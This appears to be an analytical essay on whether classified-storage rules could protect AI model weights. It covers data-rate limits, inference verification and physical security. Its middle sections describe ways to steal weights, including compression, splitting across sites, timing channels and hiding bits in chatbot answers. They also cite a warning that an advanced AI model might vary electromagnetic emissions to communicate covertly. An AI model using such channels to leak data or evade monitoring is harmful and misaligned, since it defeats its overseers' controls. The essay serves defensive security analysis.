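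The two-person rule partly compensates for weak vetting. Anyone below the highest level needs a continuous escort, and even people at that level may not be inside alone. Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights, and the company enforces this by technical means such as splitting a secret key between them. These rules would be hard for a lone thief like the guard at Orly to get around, though two employees can still conspire.

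#### Weight Enclaves

Only computers that need direct access to a covered model go into a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the protected network within a single building. These computers run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Researchers may not program interactively in the enclave, but they can test ideas elsewhere on the protected network.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary also limits how much data can leave per second, no matter who sends it, so even a hacker or dishonest employee who got past every other control could send the weights out only slowly. The rules for storing classified papers have no equivalent safeguard.

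If a model takes up *S* bits and the limit is *B* bits per second, sending out the whole model takes at least *S*/*B* seconds. A two-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. A limit of one megabit per second would raise this to 185 days, and a limit of 100 kilobits per second to about five years. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only a quarter of the time, so the company would have to account for compression when setting the limit.

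The limit also restricts legitimate work. Language models produce text in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. At four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second allows about 3,000 tokens per second. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarizing results before they leave the enclave, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning. The model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside would carry it out.

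The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft requires other controls where they aren't. It offers little protection for small secrets. Even at 100 kilobits per second, a hundred lines of code with 60 characters each would take half a second to send. A later RAND report therefore extends the five-level approach to algorithmic insights, with separate defenses.

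Thiergart and colleagues say the limit should depend on the size of the model and the threat, and they do not propose a number. In 2024, some experts told RAND that limiting output was extremely useful and need not hamper legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

Enclaves may not be connected directly to each other, so companies may exceed the limit only by moving encrypted drives or other physical media. That ban could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The drives need "appropriate physical safeguards", which the draft does not specify. The government's existing rules would be easiest to apply to these drives, because a drive awaiting a courier is about as easy to lock up as a document.

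#### Open questions and the June revision

The appendix also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, how much shielding the racks need, and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between Red Zones. These choices could greatly change the cost. An enclave the size of a rack might fit into an existing data center, while one that needs its own building would take years to plan. The appendix does not mention the missing delay rating or address whether the SCIF response times suit a data center.

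The SL5 Task Force revised the draft on June 4, 2026, without settling these questions. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is still version 0.1 and contains 43 controls. Its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* keeps the two response times and the same definition of closed storage. Its *Open Questions* lists the size of the enclave, the bandwidth limit and the value of self-certification as undecided. Thiergart's team has been building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS, an AI safety research program. These could help answer some of the questions about cost and layout.

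### Other proposals

#### The Foundation for American Innovation

A month before the SL5 draft appeared, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train AI models. It found that the standards had not been designed for these data centers. For example, they rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals unless the information is classified.

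The foundation recommended starting from SP 800-53 and adding requirements for AI, the approach that the SL5 Task Force took. It also wanted companies to tightly restrict access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training so that they can resume after a failure, because these copies are portable. It treated defense against physical attacks as a serious gap, but its summary and near-term recommendations include no wall ratings or response times for guards.

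#### NIST

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, is the closest thing to a government standard. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and recommends better monitoring, hardware that isolates data during processing, and human approval for critical actions. It also mentions that some high-security sites might limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

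The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate initiative. It sets no requirements for walls, doors or guards, so a company could follow all of its recommendations in an ordinary building. It divides a data center into four "zones", which are groups of computers with different functions, such as storage and management.

#### RAND's inference data centers

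RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. Each facility would have strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND thinks companies or agencies could build these facilities now with proven technology, although in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

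The newer design is more feasible because it does much less than an ordinary data center. It has fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's summary includes no delay rating or response time.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) described a similar approach that March. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young began with the losses they wanted to avoid, then removed every step and feature they could do without. The resulting data center has no networking, accepts only restricted physical deliveries and tolerates delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside", a criticism that applies at least partly to the SL5 draft.

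Their design also has very few people on site. This reduces the danger from insiders, which the SL5 draft addresses by having employees watch each other. But with fewer people there, the owner would depend more on alarms to detect an intruder and on off-site guards to respond.

### What companies and the government have committed to

Leading AI companies have published little about the walls, guards and alarms around their weights. They may have good reasons, since RAND recommends that companies keep sensitive details of their weight security secret at SL4 and above. The lack of published detail is therefore not evidence of weak protection, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the weights are protected.

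AI companies' public commitments have mostly concerned overall security levels or computer security. Nevo reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He wrote that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their policies since.

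Anthropic has come closest to adopting part of the SL5 design. When it introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It has also published a paper with the security company Irregular on confidential computing, in which hardware isolates the weights and users' data while a model is running. This isolation could stop the operator of a rented data center from reading the weights, and would make a stolen server less useful.

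The government's work on a standard began with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes *SP 800-239* as part of the response. The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework for a data center standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI companies.

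NIST accepted comments on SP 800-239 until September 25, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The final version would be voluntary for private companies. The companion work on buildings, perimeters and personnel, which would have to cover delay and response, also appears unfinished.

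## Would these rules protect model weights? The argument premise by premise

People can argue for storing model weights like state secrets without believing that burglary is the likeliest way to steal them. They only need to show that break-ins are worth guarding against and that the government already knows how to do it. Tested safes, standard rooms and certified alarms exist, and a company could buy them instead of inventing its own. In full, the argument has five premises:

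1. Physical intrusion is a route to the weights that matters.
2. A barrier can delay a theft for longer than responders need to stop it.
3. Detecting a theft is worth nearly as much as preventing it.
4. The institutions behind the rules, such as clearances and independent testing, can do the same job for AI companies.
5. The cost and inconvenience are bearable even for weights in constant use.

If all five premises are true, a company should keep its weights under the rules for classified material. The conclusion could still hold if the premise about delay or the one about detection were somewhat weak, but not if both were. If barriers always held until guards arrived, it would hardly matter what an owner could do after a theft, and slow guards would do little harm if discovering a theft were as good as preventing it.

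### Premise 1: Physical intrusion matters

A foreign intelligence service that wanted weights would probably prefer to attack over a network, which it can do from its own country, or to recruit an employee who is already allowed into the building. Two cases that became public in October 2026 fit this pattern, although there is no sign that anyone reached weights in either.

On September 30, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a conference room television. Nine days later, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), prosecutors say the engineer was near the room about six times in September without authority to use it. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, and the FBI says the camera recorded the engineer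 checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

If the accusation is true, this was a physical intrusion by an insider who wanted to hear conversations. A controlled door and a ban on unapproved electronics, both normal in a SCIF, might have prevented it, but a safe would not have. The case is still relevant to weights because someone who can plug a recorder into a television could plug a different device into a server that isn't behind a locked door.

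The other case involved no physical entry. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages in less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic shut off Cathedral's access the same day its monitoring flagged some of the activity. Cathedral did not reach model weights or the AI systems' code, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. The two companies dispute how serious the breach was.

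Guards and thick walls would have made no difference to Cathedral. But a foreign service could use the same kind of information to prepare a physical theft, since salary records and private messages may show who works on the weights and who is unhappy with their pay.

Two cases are too few to show how often thieves use each route, and a thief who copied weights unnoticed would not have made the news. Break-ins also matter more once a company has reduced the other risks. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent over the network, 5 percent through an insider and 1 percent by break-in, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 15.4 percent, and stopping every break-in would lower it only to 14.5 percent. If the company cut the network and insider risks to 1 percent each, the total would be about 3 percent, and stopping every break-in would lower it to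 about 2 percent.

The premise is weak for a company with ordinary computer security and much stronger for one that has disconnected its best models from the internet, as the SL5 draft requires. An outsider who can't reach the network has to enter the building, recruit someone inside or tamper with equipment before delivery.

### Premise 2: Delay can exceed response time

A safe's rating gives the minimum time that testers needed to get in. The time needed to copy weights could provide a similar delay. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table compares copying times with a 15-minute response, assuming an alarm goes off as soon as copying starts.

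| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | Responders almost 14 minutes late |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Responders almost 2 minutes late |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Responders almost 2 hours early |
| 254 kilobits per second | 1 year | Responders a year early |

Guards are the wrong people to respond to a theft over a network, because stopping it means disconnecting the line. Software could do that within seconds, but false alarms would interrupt the company's service if the software shut it down at every suspicious signal. People need time to work out what is happening. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can intervene from leaks that take days or weeks, which give a company's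 security team a chance to stop them.

A company can force a thief to steal the weights slowly by limiting how much data may leave the data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this works against any method of attack, because if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. In that respect the limit is better than a safe's rating, which covers only particular tools. Anthropic's preliminary limits on outgoing data are among more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

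#### How a thief could shorten the year

The limit of 254 kilobits per second assumes that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. If the thief compressed them to a quarter of their size, the company would have to lower the limit to about 63 kilobits per second for the theft to still take a year. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) discusses this danger and recommends strict upload limits, among other defenses.

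A thief might also use several exits at once. If ten sites hold the same model and each has its own limit of 254 kilobits per second, a thief who controls all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about 37 days. Rinberg and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. If the model is one terabyte, each server would send only 100 megabytes, which takes less than a second at one gigabit per second. A company therefore has to share one limit among all the places that hold the same weights.

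A thief can also copy the weights a little each night, keeping what they already have, like an intruder who works out a safe's combination over several visits. Anyone who can raise the limit can defeat it, so a company should require two people, and preferably a physical change to the equipment, to raise it.

#### Testing a data limit like a safe

GSA gives testers a safe, its drawings and time to prepare, and fails the safe if they get in. A similar test of a data limit would give testers control of every computer inside the protected area, because the limit is meant to work even when an attacker has that control. The testers would try to send a known file to a receiver outside by any route they can find. The result would be a rate in bits per hour, which the company could compare with the size of its model.

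The testers could easily measure the main connection, but they would learn more from trying the routes that the limit does not count. They could hide information in the timing of messages, for example by using a short pause before a message for a 0 and a long pause for a 1. They could also try radio signals, power lines and the network that technicians use to manage the cooling. Thiergart and colleagues warn in the SL5 draft that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a computer's electromagnetic emissions to communicate secretly.

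The draft includes a NIST control that requires organizations to conduct exfiltration tests, which are attempts to get data out. But each organization chooses how often to test, and Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a method or a passing score. Until someone independent runs such tests, any limit a company announces rests on its own assessment.

#### Searching the answers for hidden weights

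A public chatbot must send out far more than 254 kilobits per second, so its owner needs another way to slow a thief. A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing one of two equally good words to represent a 0 or a 1.

Rinberg and colleagues propose using a separate, trusted computer to check whether a thief has hidden data in a model's answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the trusted computer runs the same model with the same seed, it should choose almost the same words. To hide data, a thief has to change some of those words, and the trusted computer can find the changes. Runs without hidden data also differ slightly, because processors do not always round numbers identically, so a careful thief can still hide a little data among these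 differences.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could get out through the answers to less than 0.5 percent of what they could otherwise carry. If a service sends out 500 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use all of it would copy a one-terabyte model in two days. With the method in place, copying it would take at least 400 days. The method would not work if someone had trained the model itself to reveal its weights, because the trusted computer would then produce the same revealing answers.

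False alarms are a problem here, as they were for the guards at Y-12. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a company can run after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. On all four models tested, it quickly detected attackers who did not know the seed. But after 250 answers, it had still not detected some attackers who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

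At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need almost six years to copy the one-terabyte model from the same 500-gigabyte service, if each token took up four bytes. But the thief could copy a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

#### Carrying the weights out

A limit on network traffic does not restrict what people carry out. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. A thief who takes ten minutes to leave with one that already holds the weights moves them at an average of 13 gigabits per second, more than 50,000 times the limit. Tightening the network limit therefore makes physical protection more important.

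Encryption reduces this danger more than stronger steel would, as long as the company keeps the key elsewhere. But the data limit won't protect the key, since a 256-bit key can pass through a 254-kilobit-per-second connection in about a millisecond. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to store keys in a separate component that the rest of the computer cannot read.

A thief might take the encrypted drive in a burglary and later get the key from a hacker or an employee. If the company notices the missing drive before the thief gets the key, it can make the drive useless by encrypting its remaining copies of the weights with a new key and destroying every copy of the old key. To notice the loss, it needs an accurate inventory of its drives, which Los Alamos lacked.

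A quick burglary is unlikely to get a model's weights from running processors, because their working memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off and a large model usually takes up several processors at once. The greater danger is that someone attaches a device to a machine while it is running. To measure how long a chip resists, two testers with a fixed set of tools could try to read a known set of weights from a working server, in a test modeled on those for security containers.

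Delay can therefore exceed the response time, but mostly because of data limits and encryption. In a hall of running computers, the walls and guards protect the equipment that enforces those limits.

### Premise 3: Detection is nearly as good as prevention

The storage rules allow some barriers that are weak against force. This is easier to justify for papers, because an owner who knows about a theft can often change the plan or the code. How far this applies to weights depends on *r*, the fraction of the harm that the owner can still prevent after discovering the theft. Certain detection is worth *r* times as much as certain prevention. For a cipher key that protects only future messages, *r* may be close to 1. If *r* is 0.1 for weights, an alarm that reveals every theft but stops none is worth no more than a barrier that stops one theft in ten.

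The owner of stolen weights could still do several useful things:

- Find out how the thief got in, and protect the next model better.
- Look for weaknesses that the thief could discover by experimenting on the copy, then fix them in the public version or withdraw it.
- Warn the government, which might try to stop the thief from buying the chips needed to run the model.
- Search for services that run the stolen model, perhaps with the help of a hidden mark in its weights.

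None of these would take the copy away from the thief, who could run it privately and remove its safeguards. Changing the weights in the owner's version would not help either, because the stolen weights would still work. In this respect, weights are much more like a weapon design than a cipher key.

#### How quickly stolen weights lose their value

Weights may lose their value faster than weapon designs do. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a thief needs months or years to copy a model, it may no longer be valuable by the time the copy is complete. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's commercial value halved every six months. A thief who needed a year would get a quarter of the original value, and one who needed two years would get a sixteenth.

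The danger from misuse may not fall at the same rate. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model is released. An old model may also be worth more to a thief who has nothing comparable than to its owner. A company worried about competitors might accept a copying time of one year, but a company worried about terrorists would need a much longer one.

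#### Detecting a theft before it is complete

A better reply from the argument's supporters is that copying weights can be slow enough to interrupt. If the whole copy takes a year and the company notices after a month, the thief has only a twelfth of the weights. That fraction probably can't run as a model, so detecting the theft at that point is almost as good as preventing it.

This reply depends on the data limit. Detecting a theft is worth nearly as much as preventing it only if the company detects it before the thief has a usable copy. At 10 gigabits per second, the company would have 13 minutes to notice and disconnect the line, so most detection would come too late.

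### Premise 4: The institutions transfer

Locks and alarms are useful partly because organizations vet employees, test safes independently of the manufacturers, and can refuse to approve a room.

A company can do some of the vetting. Under the SL5 draft, people in the more sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel, and accept restrictions on second jobs and on what they do after leaving. But a company can't check an applicant's name against classified intelligence files. It also has less power to deter lying, because an applicant who lies to an employer usually risks losing only the job, while lying on the government's form can be a federal crime.

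Private companies can do independent testing, as UL already does when it certifies alarms at defense contractors. The SL5 draft uses another established testing scheme for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. These devices must meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard. A company must also connect two of them from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

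AI chips have no equivalent. Under the draft, the buyer tests a sample before accepting a delivery, for example to check that the chips reject software without a valid signature. This resembles GSA's tests of sample safes, but the tester is a customer that may urgently need the chips. Some better equipment is also hard to get without the government. NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The Defense Department's program for trusted chip suppliers is generally restricted in the same way.

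Accreditation is harder to replace, because an agency that supervises a defense contractor can withhold approval for classified work. An AI company could hire a private auditor to inspect its data center, and the auditor might know more about AI hardware than a government inspector. But the company could ignore an unfavorable report unless a customer, insurer or regulator insisted on a good one.

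#### Guards and criminal law

An AI company could quickly and easily meet the response requirement for classified material, because unarmed hired guards or the local police are enough.

The SL5 draft assumes an attack by a trained team from a foreign state. A hired guard may be able to delay a burglar, but should not have to fight such a team. In most of the United States, private guards are also not allowed to use deadly force merely to protect property. To protect against an armed attack, a company would need police or military forces close enough to arrive in time, which only the government can provide.

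Criminal penalties already largely cover the theft of model weights. Even unclassified weights can be a trade secret if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, so good storage also helps a company show that its weights qualify. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and up to 10 years for ordinary trade secret theft.

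The OpenAI case shows that the police and prosecutors will act for an AI company without a special arrangement. The company identified a suspect and referred the matter to the FBI. An arrest came within two weeks of the company finding the recorder. But prosecutors could not easily reach a hacker who works for a foreign government and stays in that country, and they can't undo the theft once a model has been copied.

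A company can therefore provide rooms, alarms, guards and basic vetting itself, and could hire independent testers. It needs the government for intelligence checks, protection against armed attack, and probably for an accreditor that can refuse approval.

### Premise 5: The cost is bearable

Construction is unlikely to be the main expense. For example, 10,000 AI processors would fill 139 racks. If each rack needs 70 square feet, including the space around it, the hall would cover about 10,000 square feet and cost up to $10 million to build at the SCIF prices from Area Development. If the processors cost $40,000 each, they would total $400 million, and construction would add at most 2.5 percent to that.

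Waiting could cost much more. Area Development puts accreditation at 12 to 18 months and warned in 2025 that this could double to 24 to 36 months. If the processors lose their value evenly over five years, each year they sit idle costs $80 million, eight times the higher construction figure. A company could avoid most of this loss by getting the building approved before the processors arrive, but it would have to plan the building years before knowing which model would run there. The SL5 draft lets a company approve its own rooms, which would be faster but less reliable.

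Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, which costs $438,000 at $50 an hour, or $876,000 for two guards. A company that can afford the processors can afford this too. The SL5 draft's requirement for two trusted people in each protected room could be harder to meet, because the company has to find and vet them, and they may be engineers it needs elsewhere.

#### Too little room for the answers

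The limit on outgoing data is the most serious inconvenience. At 254 kilobits per second, about 2.7 gigabytes can leave in a day. Rinberg and colleagues write that AI model providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centers every day. At four bytes per token, the limit allows about 7,900 tokens of text per second, enough for only about 160 people to use the model at once if each receives 50 tokens per second.

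*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text is usually easier to compress than weights, so compressing the answers would let a company lower the limit without losing as many of them. The paper also describes a more radical arrangement, in which users talk to a weaker model outside the protected area. The weaker model sends questions to the stronger one, which may send back only a few bits, and the weaker model then writes the full answer. This could suit difficult problems with short answers, but a user who wanted the stronger model to write a long program would lose much of the benefit.

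RAND accepts that similar restrictions limit how widely its secure data centers can be used. The premise is most plausible for a model that a company uses internally, such as for AI research, and least plausible for a chatbot with millions of users. If a company also serves the public from the same weights, locking up one copy won't protect them, because a thief will target the public-facing copy, which has the faster connection.

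The company doesn't have to bear the cost forever, though. In its report on the stricter safeguards it introduced in 2025, Anthropic said it might turn them off for a model that proved not to need them, much as a government declassifies a document. Software controls are easier to remove than a building, but a protected hall can be reused for the next model.

### What carries over and what does not

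The rules for classified storage work best for weights that nobody is using. A company can put a backup drive in a Class 5 container, inside an alarmed room, and keep a record of everyone who handles it. Some of the rules also work for running computers. A company can control the doors, install alarms, forbid anyone to work alone, and require staff to report a loss immediately.

Other parts of the system need a digital counterpart:

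| For classified papers | For weights in use | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of resistance on a container's label | Limit on outgoing data | An independent test that covers every route out |
| Motion detector | Check for data hidden in answers | Reliable detection of small secrets such as keys |
| Deadline for guards to arrive | Deadline for cutting the connection | An agreed time limit |
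| New combination after a possible disclosure | New encryption key | A remedy if the thief already has unencrypted weights |

Inspecting a safe every two hours, the permitted alternative to an alarm, would not work for running computers. Copying one terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes 13 minutes, so there is about an 11 percent chance that an inspection would happen during the theft. Even then, the inspector would see only a row of computers working normally.

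Any classified document may be kept in a Class 6 cabinet, which has no rating against forced entry. This rule also suits model weights poorly, because discovering that weights were stolen does little to repair the harm. ISOO allows Secret material to be kept in such a cabinet without an alarm, but a burglar with a crowbar could steal unencrypted weights stored that way overnight.
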